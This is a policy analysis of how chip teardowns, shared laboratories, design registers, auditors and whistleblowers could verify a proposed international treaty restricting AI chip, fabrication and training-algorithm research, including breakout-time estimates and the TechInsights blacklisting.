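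Research on nuclear warheads has developed pass-or-fail results furthest. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to check that a sealed container held weapons plutonium. Detectors measured the radiation, and an "information barrier" hid the readings and showed inspectors only a red or green light. Other researchers proposed comparing each warhead's radiation with that of a reference warhead, similar to the reference-and-compare method for chips. No treaty has used either approach.

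Chip inspectors would have one large advantage over warhead inspectors, because a laboratory can take a reference chip apart completely to prove that it is genuine. Nobody could let foreign inspectors do that to a reference warhead. Their disadvantage is that the details of a chip's circuits are hidden until someone opens it, whereas radiation passes through a warhead's casing. A person or a computer in the laboratory therefore has to see the chip's design at some point.

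### Reporting only pass or fail

The two sides could limit that exposure by doing the comparison in a building they both guard, on a computer they have both checked. The designer would load the declared layout, the laboratory would load its images, and only "match" or "no match" would leave the building. Harack and colleagues propose a jointly verified data centre for confidential calculations on AI models, and the same kind of facility could be used to compare chip layouts.

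The computer would itself contain chips that somebody had to trust. Harack and colleagues write that analysts can reliably image simple, older chips, so the part of the system that releases the result could be built from those. In warhead research, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University have already built a prototype information barrier around the 6502, a processor introduced in 1975. Such a processor could control the red and green lights but could not compare trillions of pixels, so the comparison would have to run on modern hardware, perhaps on two computers from different suppliers. Baker and colleagues suggest using different suppliers for a verifier's own equipment, because a backdoor in one device would then make the devices' results disagree, unless the suppliers had coordinated.

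Commitments could also reduce how much of a design inspectors have to see. A designer could divide the layout into 1,000 tiles and publish a code for each. Inspectors would then choose 29 tiles at random, and the designer would reveal only those, under 3 per cent of the design. The codes would prove that the designer had not altered the tiles after learning which ones the inspectors had chosen. If a tenth of the tiles did not match the real chip, the inspectors would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mismatch. This procedure would test whether the layout was genuine, but to establish the chip's performance, inspectors would have to ask specifically for a matrix unit.

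Pass-or-fail reports can still leak information if inspectors ask too many questions. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions could narrow the range of possible speeds for a chip by a factor of about 1,000. An agreement would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors could repeat them with different thresholds.

A bare "fail" would also be hard to defend in a dispute. The accused country could say the laboratory made a mistake, and other governments would have no images to examine. The laboratory could keep the evidence under the seals of both sides, and agreed experts could open it if one side challenged the result.

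### The law on reverse engineering

In most major chipmaking countries, a laboratory that owns a chip can legally take it apart. The US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 protects a chip's layout, which it calls a mask work, for ten years. Photographing each layer could count as copying the layout, but section 906 permits copying "solely for the purpose of teaching, analyzing, or evaluating" the techniques or circuitry in it. An analyst may also use the results to design a new chip if the new chip's layout is original.

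Other countries have similar exceptions. The European Union's 1987 directive on semiconductor layouts permits copying for analysis, evaluation or teaching. Japan's 1985 law exempts making a chip for analysis or evaluation, and China's 2001 regulations exempt copying for evaluation, analysis, research or teaching. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property extends the principle to the organization's members by incorporating parts of a 1989 treaty on integrated circuits that never came into force.

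Trade-secret law also usually permits reverse engineering. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, reverse engineering is not an improper way to obtain a secret, and an EU directive of the same year permits people to disassemble products they lawfully possess. China's Supreme People's Court took a similar position in 2020 for products obtained through public channels.

These exceptions have limits that matter for inspections:

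- A contract can prohibit reverse engineering, and US courts have enforced such terms. Cloud companies and governments often buy accelerators under negotiated contracts.
- A laboratory that knowingly receives a stolen chip loses much of its legal protection.
- Breaking the encryption on a chip's firmware may violate separate laws against circumventing digital locks.
- Export controls and secrecy laws can prevent a sample, or the results, from crossing a border.

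US officials have already faced the last problem. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls, but said it did not intend to act against people who obtained one only for technical analysis, including destructive testing. A Chinese laboratory would need a US licence to lawfully import the most advanced Nvidia chips.

The law therefore protects the analysis of a purchased chip but does much less to help anyone obtain a chip that is not for sale. A treaty would have to create a right to take samples and override conflicting contracts. It would also have to protect the laboratory's staff from prosecution, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does by giving inspectors diplomatic privileges.

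### The firms that publish teardowns

Most of what the public knows about advanced Chinese chips comes from TechInsights and, more recently, SemiAnalysis. Both make money from teardowns and have reasons to want attention for their findings.

TechInsights used to sell mainly one-off projects but now relies on subscriptions. Oakley Capital, a private-equity firm, says 65 per cent of TechInsights' revenue is recurring. One of Oakley's funds bought a majority stake in 2017, and another took over in March 2022 alongside the company's managers and CVC Growth Funds.

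TechInsights also sells a service for complying with export controls, the *Compliance and Supply Chain Monitor*, which links teardown results to US export categories, including the one for advanced AI chips. Its intended customers include government agencies. Selling this service gives the company an interest in export controls remaining strict and complicated, though that does not mean its measurements are wrong. Subscribers also get advance notice of planned teardowns of AI accelerators. A treaty laboratory could not offer such notice, because a country with something to hide might learn which products to keep from the laboratory.

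Ahmad and Wagner claim that TechInsights had almost no credible competition for decades, earns less than SemiAnalysis and is "currently being sold". SemiAnalysis competes with TechInsights, and no independent report appears to confirm the sale. A change of owner would matter to a verification body because the new owner might have business in China or close ties to a government. SemiAnalysis has no outside investors, but it sells custom teardowns of data-centre hardware, so its clients may have a stake in its findings.

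The two firms' rivalry offers some protection against mistakes, but outsiders cannot check everything their reports rely on. For example, Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin 9030 with the older Kirin 9020, but they had not taken the 9020 apart and used photographs published under the name Kurnal. That is reasonable for a commercial report, but a treaty laboratory would need to know where the 9020 sample came from and who had handled it.

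On 9 October 2025 China added one of the firms, TechInsights, to its Unreliable Entity List, a trade blacklist. Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025) reports that the listed companies may not trade with China or make new investments there. People and organisations in China may not do business with them or send them data or sensitive information. The listing also covers nine TechInsights subsidiaries, according to Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures.

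China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused the group of companies of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, making "egregious statements" about China, and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese businesses. It did not say which accusation applied to TechInsights. The company's main findings about Huawei's Ascend 910C had become public six days before the listing, which suggests a connection with its work on Huawei. MLex's *China blacklists Canada's TechInsights after Huawei chip teardown reports* (2025) interpreted the listing as a sign that Beijing meant to protect its chipmakers. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) emphasised that the company had exposed Huawei's reliance on foreign chips.

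The listing was still in force in June 2026, when Global Trade Alert showed no date for its removal. TechInsights could still examine Chinese phones after it was listed, and two months later it identified the process used to make the Kirin 9030. It may have more trouble getting accelerators, because a Chinese owner could break the law by supplying one. While the listing stands, TechInsights could hardly serve as a neutral laboratory for a treaty that includes China.

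### A laboratory both sides could trust

The United States would have similar doubts about a laboratory under Chinese control. The chemical weapons inspectorate avoids relying on any one country's scientists by using a network of national laboratories, including some in the United States and China. Laboratories must pass regular proficiency tests to stay in the network. At least two laboratories examine the samples that inspectors send away for analysis.

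A chip network could test its members in the same way, by giving them chips whose layouts and dimensions the organisers already know. The results would show how often each laboratory misidentifies a process or miscounts operations per cycle, which is not currently known.

Inspectors can divide a liquid chemical sample into identical portions, but two laboratories cannot both strip the same die, so each would need several chips from the same production batch. Inspectors could keep another set sealed in case of a dispute. The laboratories could also exchange their original images, so that each could repeat the other's measurements. To make it harder for a laboratory to favour its own government, inspectors could label the samples with codes and mix in a few familiar chips, although an expert would probably recognise a well-known design once the package was open.

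Both governments would need to inspect the microscopes and software, and to have their own experts present when staff opened the samples. The laboratory's budget should not depend on how many violations it found, and neither government should be able to stop the work by withholding payment. Staff would need to report their error margins with their conclusions, especially when a chip was close to the limit. A measurement 5 per cent over the limit would be weak evidence of a violation if competent laboratories routinely differed by that much.

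These arrangements would take time to develop. Harack and colleagues note that work on the equipment for checking Soviet missiles began years before the 1987 treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* points out that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed weaker ones. Safeguards against the spread of nuclear weapons, for example, covered only research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities.

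Chip inspections could also start with easier cases. An American and a Chinese laboratory could each take apart a few samples of a cheap phone processor, such as the Helio G99, and compare their measurements. Neither would have to reveal a national secret, and the two governments would learn how closely their laboratories agree before they had to rely on them for real inspections.

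## What chip evidence can and cannot show about restricted research

Chips could provide good evidence about only two of the four kinds of research that the draft treaty restricts. Research on better AI chips or finer manufacturing processes eventually results in chips that a laboratory can measure. The other two kinds, research on better training algorithms and on methods for training one model across scattered clusters, produce software that can run on existing chips.

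| Restricted research | What chips could show | What they would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Design of better AI chips | Much, once a chip exists: arithmetic units, operations per cycle, memory bandwidth | Designs that have not reached a factory |
| Better chip fabrication | Much, once a chip exists: dimensions, density, patterning | Machines and processes that have not yet made a working chip |
| Decentralised training methods | Almost nothing | The method |
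| Better training algorithms | Almost nothing, apart from hints in number formats | The algorithm |

### Research on software

Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest the treaty would leave unmonitored, would need two years for a training run of 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would prohibit larger training runs. If a new decentralised method let 50 such clusters, in 50 different buildings, share the work without losing speed, the run would take about 15 days. All 800 chips could be ordinary H100s, so taking them apart would not help inspectors discover the method.

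A lack of fast links on a new chip might be weak evidence that its designer planned to use decentralised training. Conventional training requires fast connections between chips, and the draft would let officials slow the connections in a monitored facility so that its chips could run models but not train them. Decentralised methods need less communication, so a chip designed for them could omit the fast links. But a company making a cheap chip just for running models might omit them too.

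The treaty's clause on training algorithms covers research that has advanced much faster than chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, three years of research would cut it by a factor of 27. AI chips improve by about 35 per cent a year, or a factor of about 2.5 over three years.

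Much of this research also needs few chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pre-training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models whose developers published detailed accounts of their methods. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training a language model. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, used the original papers to estimate the total operations in each set of experiments and the combined speed of the chips. A limit set at the combined speed of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and a limit on total operations set at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would also have ruled out only about half.

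Barnett's list gives a hardware figure for 23 of the innovations, and 13 of those needed less than the limit of eight H100s. Nine of the 23 were methods for spreading training over many chips. Eight of these nine exceeded the limit, and the median for the nine was about 50 H100s. Only two of the other 14 innovations exceeded it. Inspectors would therefore have a better chance of detecting research on new ways to run a large cluster than research on improving a model's structure. None of the nine methods is for training across distant clusters, which the treaty is meant to prevent. Barnett leaves methods for that kind of training to later research.

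Eight H100s draw 5.6 kilowatts at full power, less than many electric cookers. Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable".

Barnett's figures cover only published, successful experiments, so the researchers must have used more computing than he counted. But they had little reason to economise, and under a limit they could have used fewer chips for longer. Scher adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers need more computing to learn which are worth keeping. The requirements are also rising, and if the trend in Barnett's data continued, the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Even then, Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could find every cluster of that size.

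New number formats are probably the best clue a chip could offer about training algorithms. A designer is unlikely to add circuits for 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic unless it expects AI developers to use them. But the circuits can appear before the training methods that use them. Nvidia announced the H100's 8-bit format in March 2022, while Barnett dates FP8-LM, a method for training language models in such a format, to October 2023. FP8-LM's developers used the equivalent of 16 H100s, so they could have stayed below the treaty's monitoring threshold.

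Specialised circuits can also suggest what a chip's maker expects its customers to do. MIRI, the institute where Scher and Barnett work, says in its verification guide, *Summary*, that some new chips are so specialised for running models that they would probably be inefficient at pre-training. An inspector who found one could infer something about its intended use, but not about anyone's training methods.

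### From idea to mass production

Chips provide better evidence about hardware research, but the evidence comes late. The durations below are rough because they vary with the company and how ambitious the design is.

| Stage | Typical time | What exists | Who outside the design company might know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Months to years | Notes and simple software models | Nobody |
| Simulation and layout | One to two years | Logic code, then a layout | Suppliers of design software and process design kits, in outline |
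| Programmable-logic prototype | Several months, during the previous stage | The design, loaded into reprogrammable chips | Equipment suppliers |
| Test chip | Three to six months after tape-out | The first silicon | Foundry and mask maker |
| Small run | Three months to a year | Hundreds or thousands of chips | Also packagers, memory suppliers and early customers |
| Volume production | A year or more | Tens of thousands of chips or more | Anyone who can get one |

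Simulation is slow for a chip with tens of billions of transistors, so engineers also load parts of the design into field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are general-purpose chips with connections that software can rearrange. This prototype runs much more slowly than the finished chip would, but fast enough for programmers to start writing the chip's software.

A teardown of an FPGA prototype would reveal almost nothing about the new design, because the hardware is a standard product from the FPGA's manufacturer. The design exists only as data in the FPGA's memory, and in most types that data disappears when the power goes off. An inspector who entered the building while the prototype was running could copy it. A large order for FPGAs might also attract attention beforehand.

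The test chip is therefore the first silicon that a laboratory could usefully examine. By then, a company could have been working on the design for one and a half to three years, or more if it spent a long time on the original idea.

A test chip can be very small. Foundries often put several customers' designs on the same wafer to share the cost of the masks, and a designer might use its portion to try out a single matrix unit. Inspectors could find the number of operations per cycle from that unit alone, perhaps a year or more before a finished accelerator existed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors evaluate designs and examine randomly selected chips, with repeated tests throughout development. These checks are meant to confirm that agreed control mechanisms work, but the same access would let inspectors assess performance.

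Even a small production run of one carrier of wafers could supply over 60 times as many H100-sized dies as the treaty would allow in an unmonitored cluster. If the maker put all the chips in one secret building, random sampling would almost certainly miss them. They would add little to the world's computing power but could support much of the algorithm research that Barnett describes.

Commercial laboratories have usually started teardowns only after products went on sale, and have then taken between six days and a year to publish. By then, a company can already be developing several later versions, as Huawei was with its fastest phone core. When Ahmad and Wagner published their teardown of the Kirin 9030 in June 2026, that core ran at 2.75 GHz, but Huawei was already testing cores at 3.1 and 3.39 GHz in its laboratories. Later versions, with a target of about 5 GHz by 2031, were in design,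 simulation or earlier research. Outsiders knew this only because Huawei had published a roadmap, and a company breaking a treaty would not publish one.

Work on fabrication can stay hidden for much longer than work on chip design. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) described a secret laboratory in Shenzhen where former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV lithography machine. They completed it in early 2025. By December it could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

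On that second estimate, the first chip that a laboratory could take apart would appear five years after the prototype was completed. The prototype came out of a six-year government programme. The gap was even longer for ASML, which had a working prototype in 2001 but whose customers did not sell chips made with the technology until 2019.

Reuters learned of the Shenzhen machine from people who knew about the project. Huawei executive Richard Yu has since confirmed that China is developing EUV equipment but gave no completion date, according to the iXBT article *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). No chip from the machine was available to examine, and examining SMIC's current processors would not have revealed the project.

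### From a better chip to a violation

A laboratory could prove that a new chip was faster than any before it without knowing whether anyone had broken the treaty, partly because the design might predate the treaty. A large chip company develops several generations of chips at once, so it could launch a better chip two or three years after the treaty took effect without having done any new research.

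Governments could reduce this problem by having companies register unfinished designs on the treaty's first day. Each company would seal a copy of its files and publish a cryptographic commitment to them. If a suspicious chip appeared later, inspectors could open the files and compare them with the chip. But companies would have an incentive to register every half-formed idea, and turning one into a chip involves research. Negotiators would have to decide how much of that research to allow.

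Gains may also come from work that the treaty permits. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the Kirin 9030's improvement to SMIC's finer process, better layout and changes to the processor cores' design. The treaty's design clause applies only to AI chips, so it would let Huawei redesign a phone's cores. The fabrication clause covers "AI-relevant" chips, so it would probably apply to the process, which SMIC reportedly also uses for Huawei's Ascend accelerators.

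The areas of the different blocks show roughly how much of the shrinkage came from the manufacturing process and how much from design. The middle-sized processor cores shrank by 22 per cent and the graphics units by 28 per cent, even though Huawei added circuits for ray tracing, which calculates realistic lighting. If the process made every circuit 18 per cent smaller, as it did the standard cells, changes in layout and design took about another 5 per cent off the cores and 12 per cent off the graphics units.

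The gain in speed is harder to divide among its causes. On a logarithmic scale, the two extra graphics units account for roughly 70 to 75 per cent of the improvement in graphics benchmarks. An official could attribute that share to SMIC, whose process made room for the extra units, to the engineers who made each unit more compact, or partly to Huawei's decision to make the whole graphics section about 10 per cent larger. Only SMIC's contribution would come under Article VIII, and the benchmarks cannot isolate it.

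Phone chips also contain AI circuits. Ahmad and Wagner identify the Kirin 9030's neural processor, the part that runs AI programs, as an Ascend design. The previous version had one large core and one small core. Huawei added a second small core and substantially changed the layout of both types. A company could use a permitted phone chip to develop a better matrix unit, then build an accelerator with hundreds of copies after its country left the treaty. The draft treaty would let officials reinterpret what counts as restricted research, and they might have to include the neural processors in phones.

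A factory can also improve by adopting someone else's process. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Chinese foundry group Hua Hong at the government's direction. A laboratory that compared Hua Hong's old and new chips would see a large advance, even though SMIC had done the research, possibly years earlier.

Finally, a computer can become faster without better chips. According to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф*, Huawei's current strategy includes designing hardware and software together and linking its machines through a connection system called Lingqu, which Huawei says reduces delays. Such a gain would not raise a chip's peak rate, but an inspector could easily mistake it for a better chip if they judged by how quickly a whole system trained a model instead of calculating TPP from the silicon.

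A better chip is weaker evidence of a violation when the company could easily have produced it without breaking the rules. As an invented example, suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that a company is doing prohibited design work. If it is, it has a 50 per cent chance of releasing a better chip within two years. If it isn't, the chance is still 25 per cent, because of old designs and permitted work. A better chip would then raise the probability of a violation only from 10 to 18 per cent. If a register of old designs and other records cut the chance of an innocent improvement to 2 per cent, the same chip would raise the probability to 74 per cent. This example suggests that good records could strengthen the case more than a more precise teardown.

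Scher takes a similar view of a related method, testing AI models for unexplained gains in ability. He writes that such gains are not definitive evidence and can only show that officials should investigate further. Much the same would be true of a chip that exceeded the treaty's baseline.

### Hidden designs and breakout

The main argument for relying on chip evidence is that research adds little computing power unless it reaches production. To gain a large advantage, a country would need tens of thousands of new chips, and inspectors would have many chances to find them at foundries, packaging plants and data centres. Secret designers would also lose the experience that companies normally gain by selling one generation before they design the next. Inspectors who could reliably detect new chips might therefore not need to find everyone doing restricted research.

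The argument against is that a country could finish a better design in secret, leave the treaty and send the design straight to a factory. Scher and colleagues define "breakout time" as the time between a group's decision to build a superintelligence and its success. A cap on annual chip production is meant to prevent a quick breakout, but a better design would partly get around the cap because each wafer would provide more computing power.

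The size of the advantage depends on how many chips the country already has. Suppose it starts with none and wants to complete 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the largest training run that the treaty would permit. If it makes chips at a steady rate and puts each one to work immediately, the time in months is:

√(2 × operations needed ÷ (chips made per month × operations per chip per month))

Because of the square root, doubling a chip's speed shortens the wait by only 29 per cent. The table assumes production of 10,000 chips a month, each running at 40 per cent of its peak rate. The last column adds 100,000 H100s that the country can use from the first day.

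| Speed of the new chips | Starting with no chips | Starting with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the H100 | 13.9 months | 7.1 months |
| Twice the H100 | 9.8 months | 6.0 months |
| Eight times the H100 | 4.9 months | 3.8 months |

A hidden design twice as fast as the H100 would save about four months for a country with no chips and about one month for a country with 100,000. These estimates may be too high, because a factory already making the older chip could keep making it, whereas the new design would need masks, several months of fabrication and often a corrected second version. A country that had never tested its design in silicon might save no time.

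The danger would grow during a long halt. If secret designers kept up the usual pace, with performance doubling every 28 months, they would have a chip eight times as fast after seven years. They would probably fall behind that pace without test chips. Inspectors who wanted to prevent a quick breakout would therefore need to watch for test chips and small runs at foundries, as well as finished products.

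Hidden chip designs would matter more under a stricter treaty that required governments to dismantle their AI chips and chip factories. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could break out quickly if it still had its chips, but they estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more once the chips and factories were gone. With few old chips left, a country would benefit more from a finished design, although it would still need a factory to make the chips.

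Hidden advances in fabrication are more serious than hidden designs because they can give a country production capacity it would otherwise lack. A country that had secretly perfected an EUV machine could equip factories with it for years after leaving the treaty. A teardown could reveal the machine only after someone had used it to make chips. Scher and colleagues recognise the greater risk from fabrication in their trade rules, which would normally let members sell AI chips to one another but would require the treaty's governing council to approve any sale of chipmaking equipment.

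### Filling the gaps

Inspectors would need other sources for the years before a test chip exists. Suppliers of design software and process design kits could tell them which companies were preparing advanced chips, but seldom what the chips would do. Auditors inside the design companies could see the code. The draft would place American and Chinese auditors in selected high-risk organisations, including some whose legitimate projects are hard to tell apart from restricted research. A company that designed both phone processors and AI accelerators would be an obvious candidate. The United States has a domestic precedent in nuclear power, where government inspectors have worked full-time at every plant since 1978.

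Auditors and company records could also help with attribution. Chip designers log each change to their code, so inspectors could check when an improvement first appeared and which project it belonged to. Scher suggests organisations could keep a cryptographically signed record of their software to make the dates harder to change later. Inspectors could then interview the engineers about any suspicious gap. But under the draft, a researcher's own government may oversee the interview. That could prevent misconduct by foreign officials, but it could also make an engineer less willing to admit that the government had ordered the work.

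Whistleblowers may be the most important source of information about secret laboratories. The draft would protect them from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Scher proposes adding financial rewards and cites a US programme for reporting securities fraud, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

The Shenzhen project shows that insiders are valuable but hard to rely on. At least two people told Reuters about the machine within a year of its completion. But recruits worked under false names and Huawei kept its semiconductor teams apart, which meant few employees knew the scope of the work. An engineer who knew only about one mirror or circuit might not realise that a project broke a treaty.

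Some clues were public. A Shanghai institute whose team included ASML's former head of light-source technology filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, and an institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. Analysts could use such clues to choose where to look, although a treaty that banned the research would probably stop the patent filings and advertisements.

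Inspectors would then need access to the site. The draft requires a country to admit them within 24 hours of a decision to hold a challenge inspection, and allows at most 20 inspections per country each year. But the governing council has to approve each one by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own laboratories.

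Software research would need separate checks. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for methods that were not known before the treaty. A secret team could still develop an algorithm on eight chips, but it would risk exposure by using it on a large monitored cluster. The check would fail if the team had a large secret cluster, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

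AI systems could weaken several of these safeguards. Scher expects them to do a large share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty comes into force. A project might then employ very few people who could give an interview or report a violation. Inspectors could monitor what AI systems were doing on declared chips, but to monitor AI systems on undeclared chips, they would first have to find the chips.
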